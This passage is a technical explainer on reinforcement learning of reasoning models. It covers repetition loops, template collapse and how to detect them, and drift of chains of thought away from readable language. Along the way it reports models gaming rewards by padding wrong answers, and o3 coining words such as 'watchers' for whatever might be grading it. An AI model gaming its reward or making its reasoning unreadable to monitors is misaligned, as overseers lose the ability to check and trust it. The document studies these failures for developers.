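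This stabilised the length and improved accuracy, but a model that could not solve a problem could gain almost 10 points by padding its wrong answer, as long as it stopped just short of the limit. With enough training, the model began to pad its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which the researchers used as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards for longer responses. Its researchers also rewarded the number of reasoning actions in a solution, but capped that reward to limit the same problem.

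Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty. Each token receives −0.05 if it is part of a 40-token sequence that already appeared earlier in the text. If the model keeps repeating a ten-token phrase, the first match comes after five copies, and the penalty then applies to everything after the first copy. A loop of 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of about 50 points, far more than the model could gain by padding.

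The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response. It was also discounted, so that tokens long before the repetition received little of it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a token deep inside a long loop receives a penalty of about 5 points, while a sensible sentence 500 tokens before the loop receives about 0.03. Without a discount, that sentence would receive the full 50. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model trained with an undiscounted penalty scored 55.7%, compared with 57.8% for a factor of 0.99 and 58.0% for 0.999.

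Overall, the penalty shortened the reasoning and improved results. But because it scores the reasoning text, it puts direct pressure on that text and should be included in the audit of the reward. Penalizing exact copies gives the model little reason to hide its intentions, but it could teach the model to reword the same empty sentence each time. Neither the penalty nor a monitor that relies on the same count would then catch the repetition.

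A grader that fails to detect padding can have a similar effect without any explicit reward for length. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on open-ended writing, which a program can't grade. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, had a repetition score of 11.5. Training with a rubric-based method called RaR raised the score to 13.6, while the paper's own method, which compares responses in pairs, lowered it to 7.5. The score covered only the writing itself, not any reasoning behind it, but the example shows why a repetition score means little without the starting model's score for comparison.

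### Loops from training and loops from decoding

In the worst cases, a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its token limit. Training determines how likely the model is to start a loop. Decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, affects whether it can get out. Lowering the temperature, an important decoding setting, favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one.

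Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on AIME problems. At temperature zero, every model looped at least occasionally. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. The problems and the temperature were the same, so the difference must come mainly from what the small model had failed to learn.

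They explain that restating something is easier for a model to learn than making progress. Suppose the training examples move forward 70% of the time and go back over old ground 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned which of five possible steps forward is right, it gives each a 14% probability. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, and at temperature zero the model always makes it. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model that had to find paths through a graph. A higher temperature stopped the loops, but in one version of the task the paths were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, because the model still hadn't learned which steps were right.

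This model learned by imitation, as many small reasoning models do, so it is less clear what reinforcement learning contributes. Pipis and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could operate in reinforcement learning, because the model in effect learns to imitate its own best attempts. In the only pair of models that allowed a comparison, light reinforcement learning made little difference. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses, and the version with this extra training looped in 45%.

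Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Qwen3-8B fell into statement loops on 10.4% of the tasks, compared with 1.7% for the base model, which had no reasoning training. Digit loops were about equally common in both, at 19% and 21%. Reasoning training therefore seems to make statement loops more common, though this comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other training stages. Models already tend to repeat themselves after pretraining, and *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute among researchers over whether this comes from repetition in the training text or from the trained network.

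Decoding can turn a temporary loop into a permanent one. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that if the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, top-p sampling at that threshold keeps only that token. Each repetition tends to make the next one more likely, so the probability can cross the threshold within a few rounds, and the model then cannot escape the loop. Chen and Wang fed eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages ended up locked. When they sampled from all the tokens, none did.

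To find out which cause is responsible, a developer can first compare checkpoints under the same decoding settings. If loops become more common as training goes on, training is responsible. The developer can then test one checkpoint under both the settings used for training rollouts and those planned for deployment. If it loops only under the deployment settings, changing them will help, though the model may still be wasting tokens.

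Another test is to cut a response off just before it starts to loop and let a different model continue. When Pipis and colleagues did this with one of OpenThinker3's responses, all five of OpenThinker3's own continuations looped, but none of its teacher's did. During a training run, an earlier checkpoint could replace the teacher. The cut has to come early enough, because the teacher also looped when they gave it a later passage that had already repeated itself several times.

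Developers should turn off any repetition penalty in decoding while they make these measurements, since it would hide the repetition. Such penalties can also reduce accuracy. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular one, lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points.

### Measuring repetition

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already occurred in the same text:

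$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}.$$

The degenerate refund agent from the first section wrote "12 days, under 30, under 30, under 30, under 30, under 30, so refund". Ignoring punctuation, this has 14 words and therefore 12 three-word sequences. Only 6 of them are distinct, because "under 30 under" and "30 under 30" each occur four times. The repeated share is 1 − 6/12, or 50%. The healthy version, "Broken on arrival, 12 days ago, limit is 30, so a refund is due", also has 14 words but has a repeated share of zero.

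The measure does not detect the Echo Trap. The late Bandit text about picking Dragon has 17 words and no repeated three-word sequence, so it also scores zero. The repetition appears only when we compare rollouts. In the version with "so" in the middle, 13 of the 16 three-word sequences also occur in the first version.

This suggests a second measure, the number of distinct phrasings across rollouts. A program can treat two texts as the same phrasing if they share, say, three-quarters of their sequences, and then count the distinct phrasings in a group of 16 rollouts. A low count is not always bad, because a simple statement, such as that 12 is less than 30, can be written in only a few ways. The count on the same prompts at the start of training gives a baseline.

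The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression divided by its original size. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratio doesn't require choosing a value of $n$, but it depends on length, and very short texts hardly compress at all, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length. Gzip also searches only about the previous 32,000 characters for repeats, so it can miss a passage that recurs much later in a long piece of reasoning.

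The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that reach the token limit before finishing. It catches endless loops regardless of what text they repeat, and training software usually records it already. It misses loops that end before the limit, and it also counts rollouts that were making progress but needed more tokens. The rate depends on the limit, so a sudden drop may only mean that someone raised the limit.

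The results of loop tests depend heavily on their thresholds. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. When they relaxed this to 10 tokens and 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read a sample of the extra cases across models and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that reused the same algebraic expression. But the strict test is unsuitable for short texts, because a repeated ten-token phrase has to run for 220 tokens to trigger it. The Sokoban agent's reasoning averaged 90 tokens by the end of training.

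*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader test, which also flags repeated step headings, duplicate paragraphs and more than 20 self-correcting phrases. By this test, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of its responses to problems from the 2025 AIME. Duan and colleagues reported 3.3% for the same model and competition. Decoding settings may explain some of the gap, but the two tests measure different things. In the study with the higher figure, the starting model was more accurate in the responses that counted as looping (25.9%) than in the others (16.1%), so many of them can't have been loops that never reached an answer. Training with RaR lowered the looping rate to 48.1%, and rewarding each step separately lowered it to 26.5%. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of looping as a common failure of models trained this way, if that means reinforcement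 learning causes it.

All of these measures compare strings of characters, so they don't detect a model that repeats an idea in new words. Duan and colleagues found that this kind of repetition often comes before exact repetition. When they grouped sentences by the model's internal representation of them, the reasoning cycled through the same few groups before any sentence recurred exactly. A developer who waits for exact copies will therefore notice a statement loop late. The measures also compare texts only with one another, not with the prompt, so they miss template collapse.

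## Spotting reasoning that ignores the situation

Template collapse is easy to miss because the refund agent's all-purpose sentence about weighing the policy against the customer's experience looks fine in any single transcript. It becomes obvious only when someone compares the agent's reasoning about several customers. *RAGEN-2*, a paper Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to measure template collapse and an explanation of why training causes it. The measurement is useful if one knows its limits, but the evidence supports only part of the explanation.

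### Two sources of variety

Let $X$ be the situation and $Z$ the reasoning text, without the action. The total variety of the text across all situations is its entropy, $H(Z)$, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Mutual information is the part that comes from differences between situations, and conditional entropy is the part that remains within a single situation.

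Suppose an agent meets only two situations, A and B, equally often, and has only four texts to choose from. Where the table lists two texts, the agent picks each half the time. Values are in bits, and one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. The names of the four regimes come from *RAGEN-2*.

| Regime | Texts in A | Texts in B | $H(Z)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
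| Template collapse | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compressed reasoning | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-entropy collapse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually monitor entropy by averaging the model's uncertainty about each next token, given the prompt and the text so far. This average estimates the conditional entropy in the last column, so an agent can go from diverse reasoning to template collapse while the monitored entropy stays at 1 bit. The entropy could even rise to 2 bits, with mutual information still at zero, if the agent used all four texts in both situations. A fall in entropy is also ambiguous, because the agent may have settled on one good text for each situation.

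### Reports of template collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for up to 400 updates. They used four algorithms and seven tasks, including Sokoban, Frozen Lake, mathematics problems and programming. In ordinary training, their estimate of mutual information fell before the success rate did, early in the run, while conditional entropy stayed high or spiked. The reasoning also got shorter, but this happened even in a Sokoban run that used their remedy, which trains only on prompts with varied rewards, so shorter reasoning does not by itself indicate template collapse.

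Earlier papers described something similar. *GTR* (2025) reports "thought collapse" in agents that work from images and earn reward only for their final actions. The agents' thoughts became irrational or formulaic, and neither larger models nor longer training prevented it. *VAGEN* (2025), which shares several authors with *RAGEN-2*, describes agents whose responses were varied and descriptive early in training but later became short and formulaic. Some of these agents also learned generic answers that satisfied a language model acting as judge. A judge that reads one transcript at a time can easily miss template collapse, for the same reason a human reader can.

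The clearest independent case comes from translation. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model that had never seen examples of reasoning about translation. Its reasoning soon shrank to under 100 tokens. In Chinese-to-English translation, three stock sentences accounted for about 73% of the reasoning texts. The most common, at 43%, was a statement that the model would identify the key phrases and their meanings and then construct a coherent English sentence. Across 15 subject areas, the average similarity between texts was 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.51 for a model that had first learned from worked examples.

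When 43% of texts are the same sentence, conditional entropy is probably low too, so this is closer to low-entropy collapse than to strict template collapse. Counting distinct phrasings across rollouts would have detected the repetition. Translation quality, as measured by the reward, still improved. The task may not have needed much reasoning. On familiar subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to translate directly averaged 65.5 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 66.3 for their reasoning model of the same size. Generic reasoning can therefore be a sign of damage, but it can also mean that written reasoning adds little to the task.

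### Matching each text to its prompt

If reasoning depends on the situation, a reader should be able to guess the situation from the reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by Wang, Gui and colleagues, treats each reasoning text as a query that should retrieve its own prompt from the batch.

The detector starts with $P$ prompts and $G$ rollouts for each. Most of the experiments used 8 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, which gives 128 reasoning texts. A program pairs every text with every prompt. For each pair, it places the prompt in the model's context, feeds in the text, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. The model doesn't generate anything at this stage. The total, $L_j$, measures how well the text fits prompt $j$.

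Scoring each of 128 texts under each of 8 prompts gives 1,024 scores. Training already supplies the 128 scores for texts under their own prompts, but the model has to process the other 896 pairs because it has never seen those texts after those prompts. The method therefore needs no second model, but it does need additional inference, contrary to Wang and colleagues' description.

The simplest summary is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that score highest under their own prompt. If the reasoning ignores the situation, every prompt is an equally good guess, so with $P$ prompts accuracy falls to $1/P$, which is 12.5% for 8 prompts and about 1.6% for 64. A more lenient version counts a text as correct if its own prompt is among the two, four or eight highest-scoring prompts.

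The second summary also uses the size of the differences. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{matched} = \frac{L_{\text{own}}}{n}, \qquad \text{marginal} = \frac{1}{n}\log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_j}\right).$$

The matched score is how likely the text is under its own prompt, per token. The marginal score is how likely the text would be under a prompt drawn at random from the batch. The mutual information estimate is the matched score minus the marginal score, averaged over all the texts.

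If there are two prompts and a ten-token text has a log-likelihood of −10 under its own prompt and −30 under the other, its matched score is −10/10 = −1. The marginal score uses the average likelihood under the two prompts, which is almost exactly half of $e^{-10}$ because $e^{-30}$ is negligible by comparison. The logarithm of that average is −10 − log 2, or about −10.693, and dividing by ten gives −1.0693. The estimate is the difference between the two scores, about 0.069 per token, or log 2 (0.693) for the whole text. In natural logarithms, 0.693 equals one bit, the amount of information needed to tell which of two equally likely prompts produced the text.

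If the text instead has a log-likelihood of −10 under both prompts, the average likelihood is $e^{-10}$ and the marginal score is −1. The estimate is zero because the text fits both situations equally well.

### Reading the scores

The estimate for a whole text has a ceiling. The sum in the marginal score includes the text's own prompt, so the average can never be less than $e^{L_{\text{own}}}/P$. It follows that

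$$L_{\text{own}} - \log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_j}\right) \le \log P.$$

The ceiling is 2.08 for 8 prompts and 4.16 for 64, so estimates from batches of different sizes aren't comparable. A single token can also bring a text close to the ceiling. Suppose a text fits two prompts equally well except for one token, the number 12, which is 20 times likelier under the right prompt. The estimate is then 0.644, already 93% of the maximum. Replacing the rest of the text with detailed analysis of the case could add at most 7% of the maximum. A high score therefore means that something in the text identifies the prompt, but it is a poor measure of how much of the text does.

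The per-token estimate rises as text gets shorter, even when the prompt is no easier to identify. In the worked example, the same log 2 comes to 0.139 per token in a text of five tokens and 0.0069 in a text of 100. In the earlier *RAGEN* experiments, the Sokoban agents' reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90. If both texts were at the ceiling for 8 prompts, the per-token estimate would have more than tripled, from 0.0068 to 0.023, although the prompts would have been equally identifiable from either text. Because reasoning often shrinks as it becomes generic, this error can hide the decline the detector is meant to catch. Plotting retrieval accuracy, the whole-text estimate and the text length together is safer.

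Wang and colleagues also use a version that divides the difference between matched and marginal scores by the standard deviation of the marginal scores, smoothed over recent updates. This steadies the curve, but a single value is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the marginal scores vary in recent batches.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. If a batch mixes Chinese and German sources, a collapsed translation model would beat chance because the stock phrase "I will translate this Chinese sentence" identifies the language. If eight Sokoban puzzles are nearly identical, even careful reasoning may fit several of them. A developer comparing checkpoints should use one fixed set of prompts from a single task and check which wrong prompts the texts match.

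Later turns create a similar problem, because the context includes the agent's earlier reasoning. A text can match its own context just by repeating a phrase from the previous turn. One variant in *RAGEN-2* avoids this by scoring only the first turn.

In the main experiments, the model under training scores its own texts, so a drop in the estimate may come from a change in the texts or in the scorer. According to the mathematical appendix, which assumes a fixed scorer, the results are exact entropies or mutual information only if the scorer matches the distribution that produced the texts. Scoring every checkpoint's texts with the starting model would rule out changes in the scorer, though that model might be poor at judging phrasings that appeared only later.

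### The proposed cause

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* starts from reward variance. Let $g_{\text{task}}(x)$ be the average update that the task reward produces on prompt $x$, and let $s$ be the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

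If the reward variance on a prompt falls by a factor of 100, the largest possible task update falls by a factor of 10. The updates from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't shrink with it, so most of the update can come from regularisation when every rollout on a prompt scores about the same. Wang and colleagues argue that regularisation acts uniformly on every prompt and so gradually erases the differences in reasoning between prompts, while the entropy bonus keeps the text varied.

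The first half of this argument is certain when all the rewards in a group are equal, and *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof for GRPO. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that such groups kept appearing throughout the training of agents that operate phone screens, and tended to become more common.

The second half is less certain, and the two regularisation terms need to be considered separately. The case against the entropy bonus is reasonable. By the identity above, the change in mutual information equals the change in total entropy minus the change in conditional entropy. The bonus raises conditional entropy directly, but nothing in it encourages the model to write differently about different prompts. If an agent starts with the diverse reasoning in the small table and ends up using all four texts for every prompt, total entropy stays at 2 bits, conditional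 entropy rises by 1 bit, and mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.

The KL penalty should have a different effect, because it compares the model with the reference model on the same prompt. If the reference model mentions 12 days in one case and two years in another, the penalty pulls the trained model towards doing the same. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a model that stays close enough to its reference on every prompt must have similar mutual information to the reference, although the bound is too loose to use numerically. A KL penalty could encourage template collapse if the reference model were already generic, but otherwise the penalty should protect against collapse.

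The experiments also give little reason to blame the KL penalty. The translation model of Ye and colleagues collapsed with and without the penalty. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent methods based on GRPO omit it. In the supplementary plots of *RAGEN-2*, mutual information fell sharply in the baseline run but remained stable in the runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as an intervention. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these terms are the main cause of the decline.

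GRPO complicates this further, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the limit on the task update. In the *RAGEN-2* version of Sokoban, each action reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose four attempts all fail, three after ten actions and one after nine. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.9, and GRPO gives the last attempt an advantage of about +1.73, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. Wang and colleagues show that this division amplifies noise when reward variance is low. The update on such a prompt may therefore be strong but nearly irrelevant to the task, and regularisation may not dominate it. Random updates could damage reasoning, but it's unclear why they would push it towards a template.

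### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues first sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the size of the task and regularisation gradients in each. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed flat. For the lowest-variance group, they write in the main text that the task gradients "nearly vanish", but in the figure caption that substantial gradients persist and carry almost no useful signal. The first description is consistent with regularisation dominating the update, and the second with noise dominating it. The experiment measured the size of the updates, so it did not establish that the low-variance ones made the reasoning more generic.

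A second experiment comes closer to doing that. The researchers trained four copies of the same model on Sokoban. Each copy used only a quarter of the prompts in every batch, chosen by reward variance.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Mutual-information proxy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 0.95 | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 0.93 | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 0.81 | 10.7% |
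| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 0.73 | 11.0% |

Only the proxy falls monotonically, although the paper says both outcomes do. Success is slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. The difference is only one or two of the 512 validation puzzles, and the two quarters' ranges of reward variance overlap, so the experiment is best read as a comparison between high variance and almost none. In that comparison, success is about twice as high with high variance, and the prompt is easier to identify from the reasoning. If the proxy is retrieval accuracy, for which chance would be 0.125, even its lowest value is far from complete template collapse.

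This is the best evidence that low reward variance harms the reasoning, because the researchers changed the variance of the training prompts and kept the other settings fixed. However, it doesn't show why. These agents fail most Sokoban puzzles, so the low-variance prompts were probably puzzles that they failed every time. An agent trained only on those has no successes to learn from, which could make its reasoning worse regardless of regularisation. Puzzles that the agent always solves also have low variance, so training on them would help separate the two explanations. Repeating the lowest-quarter run with both regularisation weights at zero would be a more direct test. If regularisation is the cause, the reasoning should then remain specific.

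In a third test, Wang and colleagues made the moves in Frozen Lake increasingly random. Success fell, conditional entropy rose and the mutual-information proxy declined steadily. But random moves add differences in reward unrelated to the agent's reasoning, so this tests noisy rewards rather than low reward variance. A simpler explanation is also that studying the map barely increases the agent's reward when its choices barely affect where it goes. Any account of training would then predict less attention to the map.

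### Whether the score predicts success

The main argument for monitoring mutual information is that it tracks performance better than entropy does. Across runs with different strengths of entropy bonus, KL penalty and filtering, the best version of the mutual information proxy had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. That correlation is still modest, with a square of about 0.15. It may also partly reflect the filtering, which tends to raise both the proxy and success, so it doesn't show that one leads to the other.

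The pattern is much weaker across the 12 different runs in the paper's comparison of filtering methods on Sokoban. The rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and peak success works out at about −0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few runs. The most successful run solved 45% of puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36. Another run, which selected prompts by response length, had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but never solved more than 16%, and its success rate fell below 1% at some point.

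Another comparison points the same way but is harder to interpret. The researchers kept every prompt but only the half of its rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards. This run solved 16.8% of puzzles with a proxy of 0.20, while the unfiltered run solved 12.9% with a proxy of 0.83. A third run in the same table has a proxy of 1.80, which is too high to be an accuracy, so the column cannot consist entirely of retrieval accuracies and its values may not be comparable. The difference in success is also small, and the paper gives the unfiltered Sokoban baseline for this model as 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% in different places.

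These results are evidence against using the score to predict performance, but it may still be a good measure of how much the reasoning depends on the situation. An agent can succeed with generic reasoning, as the translation model did, or fail while reasoning about the right puzzle. Checking the detector against known cases would be more informative. A developer could replace the reasoning in some logged rollouts with stock text and confirm that the detector's accuracy falls to chance, then ask people to match a sample of real texts to their prompts and see whether they fail on the same texts as the detector.

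A format check can miss reasoning that ignores the situation. Wang and colleagues found runs in which almost every response had the correct structure but the mutual-information proxy was low.

### When the text only restates the prompt

Suppose the refund agent writes "The customer reports that a lamp arrived broken 12 days ago. I should weigh the policy against the customer's experience and pick the fairest outcome, which is a refund." The first sentence identifies the customer almost perfectly, so the detector gives this text close to the maximum score. But the second sentence is the same template as before, and the agent has still not compared 12 days with the 30-day limit. A model could learn to restate the prompt for harmless reasons, such as keeping the facts close at hand, and the detector would then miss a collapse in the reasoning that follows.

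One partial solution is to remove the names, numbers and phrases that the text copies from the prompt and calculate the score again. This will also remove some real reasoning, such as "12 is under 30", which is mostly copied numbers, so a lower score is a reason to read the texts, not proof of collapse. Another is to change a fact that should affect the decision, such as 12 days to 40, and sample new reasoning. Useful reasoning should reach a different conclusion, while text that merely restates the prompt will differ only in the number.

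Even then, the detector can't show whether the action follows from the reasoning, because the score doesn't depend on the action. The agent that pays because a customer wrote in capital letters would get full marks if it also wrote a correct analysis of the dates. Detecting this mismatch requires a separate test.

Swapping the input is an easier test that doesn't require the model's probabilities. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about videos, replacing each video with a random one from the same type of task. It then measured the overlap between the words in the original reasoning and the new reasoning, ignoring common words. On a scale where identical vocabulary scores 1, the overlap was 0.14 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 7 billion, so the models weren't reciting a fixed text. But low overlap alone doesn't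 rule out template collapse, in which the wording varies from sample to sample by definition. The test also needs a comparison between two samples for the same video. If those overlap just as little, changing the video made no measurable difference.

Masking part of the input can show which information the model uses. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares the probability of a model's output given the whole image with its probability when much of the image, such as 60%, is hidden. If the probability hardly changes, the model is probably relying on the text of the question. For the refund agent, the equivalent test is to hide only the date of the claim and recompute the probability of the same reasoning. If the sentences that argue for a refund are almost as probable without the date, they probably don't depend on it, even if an earlier sentence repeats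 the date.

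## Spotting drift away from readable language

A model's reasoning can respond closely to the situation and still be unreadable to anyone else. The refund agent's "Marrow twelve, lantern thirty, gate soft, pour" is an invented, extreme example. Real models have produced several milder kinds of odd text, and researchers disagree about why it appears and whether it is useful to the models.

### What drifted text looks like

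The simplest kind of drift is language mixing, such as R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the base model had learned from text in several languages, especially these two. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

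A 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI study of scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals) found that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used certain English words where they made little sense, including "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow". "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on difficult science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they weren't a reaction to being tested for misbehaviour.

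Words can also change meaning while still looking ordinary. OpenAI's 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading it. It also came to use "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for a range of things related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

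The most extreme published example comes from GPT-5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a passage in which fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" alternate with stray quotation marks, before the model introduces its "final code steps". METR picked this passage for its strangeness. More typical GPT-5 reasoning is clipped and ungrammatical, but a patient reader can follow it.

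### A test of 14 models, and a repeat

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the reasoning of 14 models. DeepSeek's R1, the successor to R1-Zero, answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o, another language model, rated how illegible each reasoning text was.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. The reasoning of Claude models was notably easier to read. Larger models tended to write less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

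Jose also cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold, so the model had to rely on the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests the illegible part was helping. However, the cut removes everything after the threshold, including any sensible steps among the nonsense, and leaves the model with less reasoning overall. It would be fairer to compare this with readable responses to the same questions, cut at the same point. If their accuracy fell just as far, the strange wording would not explain the drop.

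A more basic problem with the R1 results is that they changed when a different company hosted the model. Jose ran R1 through Targon, a company that hosts open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but a different host, Novita. The average illegibility rating fell from 4.3 to 2.3. With Targon, 20% of the responses had scored 7 or higher, but with Novita none scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. On the questions where R1's reasoning had been least legible with Targon, 78% of the answers were wrong with Targon, compared with 48% with Novita.

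Novita's version was both more readable and more accurate, so the most likely explanation is that Targon's setup was faulty. Jose found this convincing. He also conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims and that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was merely hard to follow. Jose thinks the results for QwQ, a Qwen model, depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

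The repeat doesn't show that outcome reward leaves reasoning readable, because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write more readably than R1-Zero. The readability of Claude models doesn't show this either, because Anthropic traces their reasoning back to models whose reasoning had been under some reward pressure.

If a checkpoint writes gibberish, a developer should rule out faults in the software that runs the model before blaming training. The first step is to check that the checkpoint matches its known accuracy on a standard test under the same setup. Temperature also affects legibility. Jose noticed, in a comment that nostalgebraist quotes, that lower temperatures reduce illegible text, and DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text.

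### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller try to establish mathematically when drift can happen. Let $P(z,y \mid x)$ be the probability that human language use would produce reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $\pi(z,y \mid x)$ be the model's probability of producing the same pair. They define language drift as the expected KL divergence

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right].$$

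The definition measures how much less likely the model is to write the texts a person might write. Nobody can calculate $P$, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that $P$ and any real model give every possible text a nonzero probability.

The theorem about reinforcement learning considers every sequence of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. Across all such sequences, drift has no upper limit:

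$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty.$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. They imagine a model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the least human-like text possible, then mix it with the starting model in steadily increasing proportions. As its share grows, the answers only get better, while the text before them becomes less human-like.

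The proof shows that outcome reward permits such a sequence, not that any training algorithm would follow it. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training does not in itself cause drift, and they cite other research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

For supervised fine-tuning, they consider sequences in which the model's loss on the training examples never rises, and prove that drift stays below some finite number:

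$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma < \infty.$$

The limit $\gamma$ depends on the starting model and the examples. One of its factors is the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between the human probability of a text and its probability in the training data. This ratio could be extremely large for texts hundreds of tokens long, so $\gamma$ may be too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee readable results if the examples are unreadable, as they might be if they came from a model that had already drifted.

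The remaining theorem supports the paper's most alarming conclusion, that developers cannot limit drift without limiting reward. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi).$$

The proof relies on the best possible model always giving the most probable correct answer. This model never gives the other answers that people sometimes give, so the ratio inside the logarithm and the drift both become infinite. Any model with finite drift can therefore get more reward by moving slightly towards the best possible model.

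### Why readable reasoning need not cost reward

The infinite drift in this proof comes from the answers and has nothing to do with the wording. Suppose people who attempt a certain problem get it right half the time. A model copies the reasoning of the successful people 99% of the time and of the unsuccessful ones 1% of the time. Its drift is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61.$$

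If the model improves to 99.9999%, its drift rises to 6.2, and at 100% it is infinite, even though a person might have written anything it writes. A second model that writes gibberish nine times out of ten, and otherwise writes exactly as people do, has a drift of about log 10, or 2.3. By this definition, the nearly perfect model has drifted much further than the one that mostly writes gibberish, despite being entirely readable.

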